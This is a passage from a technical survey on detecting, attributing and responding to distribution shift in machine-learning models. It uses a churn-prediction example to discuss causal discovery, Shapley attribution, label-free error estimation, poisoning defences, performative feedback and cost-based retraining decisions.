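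The algorithm runs PC on the data with time included. It reports the children of time, their other parents and all the children's ancestors. Komnick and colleagues also connect this to ordinary feature selection, since the children of time and their other parents are the variables that help predict when a record was made, once all the others are known. In the example, these are churn risk and usage. Feature selection therefore comes close to the causal answer but does not distinguish the changed variable from a parent that stayed the same.

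### Tests on planted changes

Komnick and colleagues introduced changes into artificial versions of two public datasets, Adult, which covers the incomes of US adults, and Student, which covers Portuguese school students. They took a published causal graph for each dataset, learned the probabilities of each variable given its parents, and then altered some of these probabilities. The Adult streams had about 48,800 records with an abrupt change after 25,000, and the Student streams had 5,000 records with a change after 2,000. They ran each of four scenarios ten times.

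On data without change, PC recovered the graphs poorly. In the Adult graph, it found 19 of the 38 edges with the right direction, reversed nine and missed ten. In the Student graph, it got eight of 26 edges right, reversed 16, missed two and added three false ones. Komnick and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, since the Student data have 31 variables and the Adult data 13.

The changed variables were nevertheless linked to time in most or all runs:

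- In one Adult scenario, women became more likely to work in science and technology jobs. Time was a parent of occupation in nine of ten runs.
- In the other, inflation raised capital gains, capital losses and income. PC linked all three to time in eight runs and missed only capital gains in the other two, though it had trouble with the direction of these edges.
- In one Student scenario, girls joined a school support programme. School support was the only child of time in all ten runs, and sex was its only other parent.
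- The scenario in which boys joined the programme gave similar results.

Time never had an edge to an unrelated variable.

### Why a poor graph can be good enough

Most of PC's errors in the Student data were in the directions of edges. It connected 24 of the 26 pairs it should have, and locating a change requires few of the directions. Nothing causes time, so every edge at T points away from it, and engineers can impose this as background knowledge.

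PC also needs only one separating set to rule out a change in a variable's mechanism. If the variable's distribution has not changed, the first test, which conditions on nothing, is enough. If the variable is an effect of the changed one, as contacts are of churn risk, conditioning on the changed variable often separates it from T. PC will run this test because the changed variable has an edge to T.

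A test that takes the parents from a fixed graph lacks this protection. In an earlier example, PC missed a correlation and returned the graph P → U ← Y, in which churn risk has no parents. If the average price then rises, so does the average churn risk, and a test based on that graph falsely detects a change in the mechanism of churn risk. A search over conditioning sets would still find that usage separates churn risk from T. Repeating the search with T included is therefore worthwhile after an alarm, even if the reference graph seemed reliable enough for monitoring.

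The experiments support this argument only for conditions like those Komnick and colleagues created. All the changes were abrupt, and each scenario had only one strength of change. The data came from known graphs with every variable recorded, so there were no hidden confounders. The researchers limit their conclusion to "sufficiently strong" drift. Ten successes in ten runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%.

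Detecting smaller changes takes far more data. With a test designed for this kind of change, the service needs about 80 customers on each side of the change to detect the halved effect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. If the effect falls only from 0.8 to 0.7, it needs about 1,250 on each side. A general test that does not assume linearity would usually need more. PC deletes an edge whenever a test fails to find dependence, so a missing arrow from T is weak evidence that a mechanism is unchanged.

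### Comparing graphs from before and after

According to Komnick and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead use NOTEARS to learn one graph from the data before the drift and another from the data after it, and explain the drift by the difference between the graphs. This comparison can show what happened to each edge, whereas an arrow from T to contacts indicates only that the mechanism for contacts changed, not whether the edge from churn risk weakened or disappeared.

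However, learned graphs also differ for other reasons, such as sampling error and the sensitivity of NOTEARS to scale. Suppose the variance of prices rises from 1 to 4 and nothing else changes. The true chain had the lowest squared error before the change, but its error is now 7, while the graph with the first arrow reversed has an error of 6. NOTEARS could then wrongly report that the edge between price and usage had reversed. Standardising each period separately would remove the units, but a change in a variable's spread would then alter the edge weights. Comparing learned graphs is safer for finding which pairs of variables gained or lost a connection than for finding reversals.

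### Replacing one mechanism at a time

If several mechanisms have changed, engineers may want to know how much each one contributed. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, answer this by swapping old mechanisms for new ones in a known graph. For the joint distribution, the answer is simple. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution P̃ from the old distribution P is a sum with one term per mechanism:

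D(P̃ ‖ P) = Σⱼ D(P̃(Xⱼ | paⱼ) ‖ P(Xⱼ | paⱼ)),

where each term averages over the new distribution of the parents. When the effect of usage halves, the total is 0.1, and all of it comes from the mechanism of churn risk.

More often, the question is why a single variable changed, such as why average churn risk went up. Suppose the average price rises by 2 and the effect of usage on churn risk halves. The average churn risk then depends on whether the old or new version of each mechanism is used.

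| New mechanisms | Average churn risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Price | 0.8 |
| Churn risk | 0 |
| Both | 0.4 |

The contributions depend on the order of replacement. If price comes first, it adds 0.8, and the new mechanism of churn risk then subtracts 0.4. If churn risk comes first, it adds nothing, and price then adds 0.4. Budhathoki and colleagues average over all orders, which gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Price gets 0.6 and churn risk gets −0.2, which add up to the rise of 0.4. Churn risk gets a negative value because the weaker effect of usage offset part of the price rise. Usage and contacts get zero because their mechanisms stayed the same.

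The result also depends on the chosen summary. If only the effect of usage had changed, the average churn risk would have stayed at 0, so no mechanism would have been assigned a contribution. But the variance would have fallen by 0.6, entirely because of the mechanism of churn risk.

Estimates from two samples always differ slightly, so an unchanged mechanism would usually receive a small contribution by chance. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first test whether each variable is independent of the period given its parents. If the test finds no change, they estimate the mechanism from both samples together and set its contribution to zero. In simulations with up to five variables, linear regression recovered the true contributions well, with a total error across the variables that averaged 0.29 with 500 observations. Boosted trees, which do not assume linearity, did worse, especially when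 the changes were large.

These simulations assumed the correct graph, and attribution depends on the arrows much more than localisation does. In the wrong graph P → U ← Y, churn risk has no parents, so the method would attribute the whole rise of 0.4 to churn risk itself. The service would then look for a change in customers' loyalty, even though its own price rise caused the increase.

### Combining regression and reweighting

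To fill in the table from data, the service has to estimate averages for combinations that never occurred, such as new prices with the old mechanism of churn risk. It can use regression, learning from old customers how churn risk depends on the features and then averaging the predictions over new customers. It can also use reweighting, which averages the churn risk of old customers but gives more weight to those who resemble new ones.

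Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, combine the two. With g(X) as the regression and a(X) as the weight, the estimate for two mechanisms is

E_new[g(X)] + E_old[a(X)(Y − g(X))].

The second term corrects the regression's errors. If the regression wrongly predicted a churn risk of zero for everyone, the first term would be 0, but with correct weights the second would be 0.8, the right answer. If the regression is correct, its errors average zero at every value of X, so the second term averages zero even if the weights are wrong. With more mechanisms, the estimator needs either the right regression or the right weights for each step.

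In 1,000 simulated datasets, the combined estimator was as accurate as the correctly specified method when only the regression or only the weights were wrong. When both were wrong, its errors were significantly larger than with correct models. The estimator also provides confidence intervals, which help engineers judge whether a small contribution is more than noise.

Reweighting requires enough overlap between the two periods. After a price rise of two standard deviations, few old customers resemble the new ones, so if the service weights by price, 1,000 old customers provide only about as much information as 18 equally weighted ones. Churn risk here depends on price only through usage, so the service could instead weight by usage alone, which would raise the 18 to about 450. Knowing the graph can therefore make the estimate much more precise.

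Computation also limits the use of Shapley values, which need an estimate for every combination of mechanisms. The churn system needs 16 estimates, and a system with 20 mechanisms needs over a million. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues also describe a method that needs less computation because it replaces each mechanism only once, in causal order. In the example, it attributes 0.8 to price and −0.4 to churn risk. This method is a sensible choice when the effect of one change depends little on the others.

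Both papers compared the incomes of men and women in the US, using a causal graph in which education affects occupation and both affect income. Budhathoki and colleagues used 1994 census data on who earned more than $50,000 a year, and attributed nearly all of the difference to men and women with the same education holding different occupations. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues used 2015 survey data, in which men earned $7.91 more per hour. Differences in education narrowed this gap and differences in occupation widened it by slightly more, but most of the gap came from men and women with the same education and occupation earning different wages.

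The two results come from different years, outcomes and estimators, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they show that attributions are hard to check on real data, where nobody knows the true contributions. The last mechanism's estimated contribution also includes the effects of anything the graph leaves out. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues give the example of work experience, which their data did not record.

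### Changes in a regression that are not causal

In *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization*, Huang, Peters and Pfister (2024) show how to tell whether a change in P(Y | X) reflects a change in how Y responds to its causes, without requiring a causal graph. They define a regression change point as a time when the coefficients or residual distribution of a linear regression of Y on all features change. The change point is causal if the regression on every subset of the features also changes, and non-causal if the regression on at least one subset remains stable.

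Suppose the effect of churn risk on contacts halves. The best predictor of churn risk from usage and contacts changes from −0.537U + 0.470C to −0.713U + 0.312C, so this is a regression change point. But the regression on usage alone is still −0.8U with the same residuals, so the change is non-causal. If the effect of usage on churn risk halves instead, the regressions on all eight subsets of price, usage and contacts change. Non-causal changes can still be more harmful than causal ones. As calculated earlier, halving the effect of churn risk on contacts raises the deployed model's error more than halving the effect of usage on churn risk does.

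The test for a causal change point within a stretch of data has three steps.

1. Choose a subset of the features and split the stretch in the middle.
2. Fit a regression to each half and use a Chow test to check whether the coefficients and residuals agree.
3. Repeat this for every subset, and report a causal change only if all the tests reject.

No correction for multiple testing is necessary. If there is no causal change, at least one subset is stable, and a test at the 5% level will wrongly reject that subset at most 5% of the time.

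In simulations with four features, the test had the correct false-alarm rate. Its power was highest for a change in the middle of the stretch and lowest for one near the ends, where one half mixes old and new data. Another experiment had one causal change point in the middle of the data and a non-causal one on each side. As the sample grew, the estimates from a standard method that looks for a single break in the regression converged to one of the non-causal points. Those from a new method, which looks for the split that leaves a stable subset on each side, converged to the causal point. When the true change was near either end, the new method's estimates were too close to the middle.

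The approach has been tried only on simulated data, with linear models and complete records, so it suits an investigation after an alarm better than continuous monitoring. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so 20 features would require over a million tests. The approach can also miss a real change. If the effect of usage halves while the variance of e₂ rises to 1.6, the overall distribution of churn risk stays the same, so the empty subset is stable and the test classifies the change as non-causal.

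Hidden confounders cause the opposite error, in which a mechanism appears to change but hasn't. In an example by Huang, Peters and Pfister, a hidden variable H affects both a feature X and the outcome Y, with Y = X + H + noise. When H stops affecting X, the slope from regressing Y on X falls from 5/3 to 1. The regressions on all subsets of the observed features change, so this counts as a causal change point, although Y still depends on X and H exactly as before. The confounder drift that Barboza and colleagues describe can produce the same result.

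## Estimating the harm and choosing a response

Once the subscription service knows which mechanism changed, it still has to find out how much worse its predictions have become. It can measure the error directly after enough outcomes have arrived. Until then, it has to estimate the error from old labeled records and new unlabeled ones, and the estimate depends on what it assumes about the change.

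### Estimating the error without labels

The standard method is importance weighting. It gives each old record the weight w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x), which is above 1 for kinds of customer that have become more common, and then takes the weighted average of the model's loss. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 0.5 for heavy users and 1 for light users. If the share of heavy users falls from 50% to 20%, the estimated error rises from 0.75 to 0.90. The estimate is correct if every kind of new customer also occurs among the old ones and P(Y | X) has stayed the same.

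Importance weighting can misestimate a model's error when P(Y | X) changes, as the churn model shows. In the training data, the model's expected squared error is 0.671 at every value of usage and support contacts, so importance weighting returns 0.671 for any new mix of customers. If the effect of usage on churn risk halves, the true error is 0.761. The features also change, but they don't determine the error, because a different change, with an error of 1.022, would produce exactly the same features, as an earlier example showed.

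Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that no method can correctly estimate accuracy without labels under every kind of shift. An arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be determined without labels only if assumptions about the shift, combined with the old data and the new features, leave a single possible P(Y | X).

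Locating the change can supply the missing assumption. Suppose the service knows that a chatbot has replaced its support line and that nothing else has changed. It can replace the contacts in old records with draws from their current distribution, leave the price, usage and churn risk as they were, and run the model on the result. This gives the correct error of 1.307 before any new label arrives.

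Other methods use the model's confidence, the probability that a classifier assigns to the class it chooses. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence (ATC). If a model was wrong on 10% of old cases, ATC finds the confidence level that 10% of those cases fell below. If 15% of new cases fall below the same level, it estimates an error rate of 15%. On image and text datasets, ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. However, they stress that ATC too must fail for some shifts.

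Confidence, like any statistic computed from the features, cannot respond to a change in P(Y | X) that leaves the features unchanged. Comparing several confidence scores can at least give a warning. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) presents an estimator for changes in how data are acquired, and recommends treating strong disagreement between the scores as a sign that the shift may be more severe than a change in acquisition.

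### Population change or pipeline fault

In the earlier music-streaming example, a drop in recorded activity could mean that customers had lost interest or that a database join had failed. Leest and colleagues used this case in their work on counterfactual model testing to measure how much a wrong assumption about the source of a shift distorts an estimate. They trained a churn classifier on real streaming data and created three shifts. In the first, less active users became more common. In the second, a failed join set recorded activity to zero for a random half of the records. The third combined both.

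They then estimated the classifier's F1 score for predicting who would leave, using importance weighting and, separately, optimal transport, which pairs new records with similar old ones and carries the old labels over. The table gives the mean absolute error of each estimate over 30 draws, along with the error from assuming that the score had not changed.

| Shift | No change assumed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
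|---|---|---|---|
| Less active users | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting treats a recorded zero as real inactivity. After the failed join, it gives more weight to old customers who really were inactive and often left, although many of the new zeros belong to active customers. Optimal transport assumes that the recorded features changed while the outcomes stayed the same. This is true of a failed join, but when customers really do become less active, more of them leave and the old labels no longer fit. When both changes happened at once, each method did worse than assuming no change.

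To estimate the harm, the service reproduces each change on old labelled records as it happened. For a pipeline fault, it reads the failure rate from the pipeline's logs and damages the same share of old records, filling the gaps as the live system does. For a population change, it reweights the old records using only variables that the fault did not affect. It then runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known labels. To estimate the gain from repairing one fault, it repeats the test with that fault undone.

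Suppose the join in the running example fails for 30% of customers, chosen at random. Setting usage to zero for 30% of the old records gives an error of 0.7 × 0.671 + 0.3 × 1.031 = 0.779, so repairing the join would reduce the error by 0.108. Importance weighting would still give an error estimate of 0.671.

Leest and colleagues tested the remedy on twelve public tabular datasets and three prediction problems over time (churn, trip duration and loan default). They simulated missing data, stale data and changed feature definitions. Reproducing both sources of change usually gave the smallest errors. For churn with missing data, the mean error of the estimated F1 score was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting, 0.112 for assuming no change and 0.157 for optimal transport. Exceptions included the F1 score for loan default with missing data, where assuming no change did best. Reweighting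 the population improved the estimate of the gain from a repair in every comparison.

A simulated twelve-week deployment, in which labels arrived after 37 days, showed how such estimates can set priorities. In week 6, a join failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing the join would have gained little, while correcting a changed payment mapping would have gained the most. In week 12, refreshing an outdated activity table would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have found fewer of the customers who left. The reweighting did not reproduce a sharp loss of performance in week 8, when the churn rate nearly doubled, so the method missed it. None of the simulated faults had caused that loss.

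These results assume that engineers have correctly identified the faults. When four faults occurred together, the estimates became less accurate as the share of identified faults fell. The necessary logs are also often missing. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations. Participants in six groups tracked statistics on their model's predictions, but only two groups tracked which operations produced which data, and only one tracked how fresh the feature tables were.

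Engineers can use the causal system maps that Leest and colleagues proposed in 2025 to search for the cause of a shift in stages. They first find the subsystem where the shift begins, which may be the data pipeline, the model server or the application that acts on predictions. They then open a more detailed graph of that subsystem and look for a component whose behaviour changed, such as a parser that started producing errors. If the data had already shifted before entering the pipeline, they check whether outside events, such as a service outage, explain the shift. The search can end without an answer, because an unrecorded cause and an undetected fault may look the same.

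### Dividing the loss among mechanisms

When several mechanisms have changed, the service's operators need to know which ones account for the lost performance. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) adapt the mechanism-swapping method described earlier to measure how each new mechanism affects the model's average loss, rather than the distribution of a variable. They estimate the loss for each combination of old and new mechanisms by reweighting old records. Each record's weight is the product of one density ratio for each new mechanism in the combination, and the ratios are estimated with classifiers trained to tell old records from new ones. They then use Shapley values to divide the total change in loss among the mechanisms.

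Suppose the average price rises by 2 and the effect of usage on churn risk halves. The model's error is 0.671 with neither change, 0.671 with only the new prices, 0.761 with only the new mechanism of churn risk, and 0.833 with both. Each change's share of the rise is the average of the error it adds when introduced first and when introduced second. This is (0 + 0.072)/2 = 0.036 for price and (0.090 + 0.162)/2 = 0.126 for the mechanism. The mechanism contributes more to the rise in error, whereas price contributed more when the same two changes were judged by their effect on average churn risk.

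A mechanism's share of the loss can differ from the gain from repairing it. If the service refits the effect of usage, the error returns to 0.671 and the higher prices become harmless again, so this one repair recovers the full 0.162. The gain from each possible repair is therefore worth estimating alongside the Shapley values.

Like the attribution methods described earlier, this one needs a correct and complete causal graph and enough overlap between old and new records. If the mechanism of Y has changed, it also needs new labels.

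In their main case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on data from Midwestern US hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care, then applied it to hospitals in the South, where they had data on only 250 patients. They had removed older patients from the training data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the loss to age. Adding older Midwestern patients reduced the loss by 36.6%, and worked better than retraining on the Southern patients, alone or combined with the original data. This is encouraging evidence for targeted repairs, although the researchers had created the age shift themselves. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same approach to image segmentation, to separate the effect of a new scanner from that of a new annotation protocol.

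An average can hide a large loss in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIFT, a method that looks for such groups without a full causal graph. It first tests whether the loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance in any sufficiently large subgroup, separately for changes in P(X) and in P(Y | X). If it has, SHIFT tests whether a change involving only a few variables could explain the rise, and reports every explanation it cannot reject. With little data, it may fail to reject wrong explanations, so a reported variable is only a candidate.

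In one test, a model trained to predict public health insurance in Nebraska lost 13.7% of its accuracy in Louisiana, and SHIFT linked the drop to demographic variables. The researchers compared two ways of updating the model using the AUC, the percentage probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup and variables gave an AUC of 74.8, compared with 73.0 for retraining the whole model and 69.2 for the original. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so the advantage over full retraining is uncertain.

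In another test, a model that predicts hospital readmissions did worse at a second hospital. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits for both kinds of change, which can mean that a variable is defined differently. The two hospitals had indeed extracted this feature differently. After Singh and colleagues corrected the extraction, the loss from the change in P(X) was no longer significant.

### Matching the response to the cause

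When a change has a single cause, the mechanism involved usually determines which adequate response takes the least work. The table gives the churn model's error before and after each response, assuming there is enough data to carry it out. For the faulty join, the figures cover only the affected customers.

| Cause | Response | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price rises | Leave the model alone | 0.671 | 0.671 |
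| Join records usage as zero | Repair the join | 1.031 | 0.671 |
| Churn risk rises by 0.5 for everyone | Recalibrate | 0.784 | 0.671 |
| Effect of usage on churn risk halves | Refit that mechanism | 0.761 | 0.671 |
| Edge from churn risk to contacts disappears | Drop contacts | 1.307 | 1.000 |

Recalibration adjusts the model's outputs without changing how it combines the features. If churn risk rises by 0.5 for everyone, the predictions are on average 0.336 too low, and adding 0.336 to each one corrects them. The service needs only enough labels to estimate this one number.

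Refitting one mechanism is easy here because the predictor is built from the mechanisms. With the new effect of usage, the predictor becomes (−0.4U + 0.7C)/1.49. Many machine-learning models don't have separate parts for each mechanism, so engineers have to approximate a single-mechanism refit, for example by updating the model only for the affected subgroup.

Dropping an input also requires new weights for the remaining ones. If the service deleted the term for contacts and kept −0.537U, it would give usage too little weight. It can learn the correct predictor, −0.8U, from old labelled records alone, because the link between usage and churn risk has not changed.

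A simpler model can serve as a fallback during a repair. For customers whose usage is missing, the best predictor that uses only contacts has an error of 0.956, compared with 1.031 for the full model with usage set to zero. Retraining would be the wrong response to this fault. If the join failed for everyone, a retrained model would learn to ignore usage, and its error would stay at 0.956 even after the join was repaired.

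Retraining the whole model on new data makes sense when several mechanisms have changed, or when the causal graph is not reliable enough to justify updating only one. Retraining also requires a decision about what to do with the old data. In simulations by Barboza and colleagues, resetting a model after an alarm helped in some cases of endogenous drift and hurt in others. They suggest that a reset helps when the old data contradict the new relationship. If the data have only moved into a region with few training examples, the old data remain valid and the model needs more examples from that region.

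### Too little data after a change

Right after a change, there are few records from the new conditions, and even fewer have labels. Suppose the effect of usage halves, which adds 0.090 to the churn model's error. If the service re-estimates only this effect, it needs about 8 new labelled customers before the updated model is better than the old one on average. If it relearns the weights of both features from new customers alone, it needs about 18. A linear model with 98 more, uninformative features would need about 850 to relearn all its weights. Correctly locating the change therefore saves more data as the model gets larger.

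Barboza and colleagues tried to make up for missing data with synthetic records from the generator they had fitted to the first half of the electricity data. Before testing began, they gave up to 10,000 of these records to each of three learners, which had to predict whether the price would rise or fall.

When labels arrived immediately, 10,000 synthetic records raised average accuracy over the next 500 real records for all three models: from 80.2% to 83.3% for an adaptive random forest, from 78.4% to 81.7% for an ensemble called IncA-DES, and from 80.1% to 85.8% for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tabular data.

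With delayed labels, the results depended strongly on the amount of synthetic data. Over the next 100 real records, IncA-DES gained 9.0 percentage points with 100 synthetic records but lost 10.8 with 10,000. The random forest gained 4.4 points with 5,000, while TabPFN did not benefit from any amount. Barboza and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduced outdated relationships. A few such records help a learner at first, but thousands can outweigh the real data, especially when labels arrive late.

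This is limited evidence for synthetic data as a response to drift. On 100 records, a gain of 9.0 points means nine more correct predictions. The researchers compared the synthetic data only with no additional data, so the gain may not come from the causal graph. They also generated the synthetic data before testing and did not update any mechanism after a detected change, which they leave to future work.

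A generator with an updated mechanism would avoid the outdated relationship, but its output would be only as accurate as the update. If the service estimates the new effect of usage from 20 labelled customers, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.2. Ten thousand synthetic records generated from that estimate would all share its error. Synthetic records can help retrain a model that has no separate mechanisms, but they add no information about the change.

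### When someone manipulates the data

Retraining assumes that new records reflect how the world now works. That assumption holds for the fraudsters mentioned earlier, who change their methods but keep a normal profile, so retraining on correct labels is the right response to them. Solozobov contrasts such evasion with poisoning attacks, in which attackers insert false records to teach the model a relationship that suits them.

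A small share of false records can distort a model's estimates. Suppose attackers add records in which usage and churn risk are both 4, and these make up 5% of the training data. The estimated slope of churn risk on usage goes from −0.8 to about −0.1. Each value is possible on its own, but the churn risk is 7.2 standard deviations above what the mechanism predicts for that usage. A test of the mechanism would easily detect this, but an automatic system might classify it as target drift and retrain on the false records.

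Attackers can also target drift detectors. *Online AutoML* (2026), which studies attacks on networks of connected devices, warns that poisoned records can set off false alarms and make a learner reset too early. It is therefore safer to keep suspicious records out of training until someone has checked them, and to test every new model on verified records before deployment.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a mathematical guarantee for models that learn continuously. The guarantee covers any strategy used by attackers who watch the model and adapt to it, but it assumes that each record has a fixed probability of being poisoned and that the false records come from a known set. A service that cannot limit what attackers submit, or how often, cannot rely on this guarantee.

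### When the model changes its own data

A model can also change the outcomes it predicts, which researchers call performative prediction. If the subscription service offers discounts to customers with a high predicted risk of leaving, fewer of them leave. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example of the opposite effect, in which a model's prediction of a high risk of death influences treatment in a way that confirms the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining may not solve the problem, because each new model changes the data again.

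Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses this process with a simple model. The average outcome for a given kind of case is s + βf, where s is the part that does not depend on the model, f is the deployed prediction and β is the strength of the feedback. With unlimited data and squared error, each retraining gives

f_new = s + βf_old.

Suppose a group of customers has a churn risk of 3 without discounts, and discounts reduce it by half the predicted risk, so β is −0.5. The first model predicts 3. The resulting discounts lower the actual risk to 1.5, so the second model predicts 1.5 and the service offers smaller discounts. The risk rises to 2.25, then falls to 1.875, and settles at 2. If β were −1.2, successive models would predict 3, −0.6, 3.72 and −1.46, and the swings would keep growing.

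Retraining settles only if β is between −1 and 1. Hardt proves that a penalty δ on large predictions widens this range, because it divides the right-hand side of the equation by 1 + δ. With β = −1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions settle at 0.94, which is too low because the actual risk is then 1.88.

Two rounds of retraining are enough to correct for this. β equals the ratio of the second change in the predictions to the first, multiplied by 1 + δ. In the example without a penalty, the predictions change by −1.5 and then by 0.75, which gives the correct β of −0.5. The service can then calculate that s is 3. It should use s to decide who gets a discount, because the settled prediction of 2 already includes the effect of the discounts.

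The calculation fails if the environment changes at the same time. Suppose s falls from 3 to 2 between the two rounds, perhaps because a competitor closed. The predictions are then 3, 1.5 and 1.25, and the estimated β is 0.17. The service would conclude that its discounts slightly increase churn. Hardt notes that distinguishing feedback from drift using successive predictions requires further assumptions.

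A monitor has the same difficulty, because if the causal graph leaves out the discounts, their effect looks like a change in the mechanism of churn risk. The service can avoid this false alarm by recording each discount and adding it to the graph as a cause of churn risk, provided that some customers with similar predictions get no discount. In three of Leest and colleagues' focus groups, practitioners reported that their system's actions hid the outcomes they needed to check it. The service can keep some of these outcomes visible by withholding the discount from a small random group. Churn in that group shows the risk without discounts, so the service can use it to detect real drift and as training data free of the model's influence.

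## Deciding when to retrain

The subscription service has to decide whether to retrain its churn model before it can be sure that anything has changed. It may pay to retrain after a false alarm, or keep a model that loses money every day. A drift test does not measure the costs that determine which mistake is worse.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a harmful change has occurred, c the cost of retraining, and L the loss that a new model would avert before the next scheduled retraining. If the service retrains, it pays c. If it keeps the old model, it can expect an avoidable loss of pL. Retraining therefore pays when pL > c, or

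p > c/L.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reaches this rule by comparing the two possible mistakes. Retraining a stable system incurs what Katz calls a churn cost, and keeping a model after a shift incurs a bias cost. The threshold for p is the churn cost divided by the bias cost. This matches the formula above if retraining costs the same whether or not the system has shifted, and the bias cost includes only losses that retraining would remove.

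In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000, which covers four hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour and an allowance for the risk of a bad deployment. Stale forecasts lose $500 a day, so retraining pays if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. This assumes the shift is certain. If its probability is only 50%, the threshold doubles to four days. Katz recommends repeating the calculation with each cost doubled and halved to find which costs change the decision and therefore need better measurement.

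To apply the rule to the churn model, suppose the service handles 1,000 customers a month, each unit of squared error costs it $2 per customer in badly aimed discounts, and retraining costs $1,000. When the edge from churn risk (Y) to support contacts (C) disappears, the model's error rises from 0.671 to 1.307, which costs an extra $1,272 a month. Retraining lowers the error only to 1.000, because contacts no longer carry information about churn risk. Retraining therefore saves $614 a month, and the other $658 is lost either way.

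If the next scheduled retraining is six months away, L is $3,684 and the threshold is 1,000/3,684, or 0.27. Counting the whole rise in error as avertable would lower the threshold to 0.13, so the service would retrain at about half the probability of change it should require. If only one month remained, retraining early would cost more than it saved, even if the change were certain.

### How a causal alarm changes the calculation

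The avertable loss depends on which mechanism changed. The table uses the same costs and a horizon of six months.

| Change | Error before retraining | Error after retraining | Loss averted | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price rises | 0.671 | 0.671 | $0 | Never pays |
| Effect of Y on C halves | 0.941 | 0.891 | $600 | Never pays |
| Effect of usage on Y halves | 0.761 | 0.671 | $1,080 | 0.93 |
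| Edge from Y to C disappears | 1.307 | 1.000 | $3,684 | 0.27 |

An alarm from a test on a single feature could come from any of these changes, so the service has to weight each avertable loss by the probability of that change and compare the total with c. If a price rise is 80% likely and a lost edge 20% likely, the expected gain from retraining is 0.2 × $3,684, or $737, which does not justify it. If tests of the mechanisms then raise the probability of a lost edge to 85%, the expected gain is $3,131.

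A causal alarm can supply that evidence quickly. In the earlier calibration example, only one alarm in six was real. That probability, 0.17, is below the threshold of 0.27, so the service should not retrain on the alarm alone. But if the edge has disappeared, each new customer's usage and contacts add an average of 0.167 to the log odds of a real change, even without a label. Twenty more customers typically raise the probability to about 0.85. Waiting for them costs about $12 if the change is real, whereas retraining at every alarm would waste $1,000 five times out of six.

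Knowing the mechanism can also allow earlier retraining. Until labels from the new conditions arrive, ordinary retraining would reproduce the old weights. If the service's operators know the edge is gone, they can drop contacts as an input and refit the model on old labelled records. If labels take six months, this earlier retraining accounts for the entire $3,684.

As further evidence, Katz suggests comparing the deployed model with a small "shadow" model fitted to recent data. If the shadow model does much better, the world has probably changed. If both do badly, the fault may lie in the features, the labels or the pipeline. This comparison can mislead. After the faulty database join, a shadow model would do better by ignoring usage, but the right response is to repair the join.

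### Policies that take account of cost

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, estimate the loss from keeping an old model based on the queries it has to answer. Their example is a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the model's average error on new sales rises, but retraining would not help these customers. Their method, CARA (Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm), therefore gives more weight to errors on labelled records that resemble the current queries. The staleness cost is this weighted error minus the same weighted error on the model's training data.

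CARA has three versions. One retrains when the staleness cost passes a threshold, one when the accumulated cost does, and one at fixed intervals. Each version chooses its threshold or interval by minimising the total cost on past data. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared them with an "oracle" that has access to all future data and so finds the sequence of decisions with the lowest total cost. The table shows how far the total cost exceeded the oracle's, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

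| Dataset | CARA with threshold | Never retrain | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 17% | 286% | 157% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 141% | 86% | 100% |
| Forest cover | 26% | 189% | 74% | 57% |

The drift detectors do badly here partly because they don't account for the cost of retraining, and partly because the comparison uses the staleness cost that CARA is designed to minimise. On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained 20 times and CARA about twice. But ADWIN was more accurate on all three datasets, reaching 80% on forest cover compared with CARA's 66%. CARA is a good choice when retraining is expensive and some loss of accuracy is acceptable.

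Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) object in *When to retrain a machine learning model* that the staleness cost assumes a task of constant difficulty. For example, after the edge disappears, the churn model's error is 0.636 higher than on its training data. CARA would count all of this increase as staleness cost, although retraining can recover only 0.307.

Regol and colleagues instead minimise the total cost of retraining and prediction errors over a fixed number of periods, T. They prove that the best schedule contains at most T − √(α/D) retrainings. α is the cost of retraining divided by the cost of one unit of error over one period, and D is the largest difference in error between models trained one period apart. In the churn example, T is six months, α is 0.5 and D is 0.307, so the service should retrain at most four times. The bound is loose because it allows for a new change every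 month, but it can rule out retraining altogether when α is very large.

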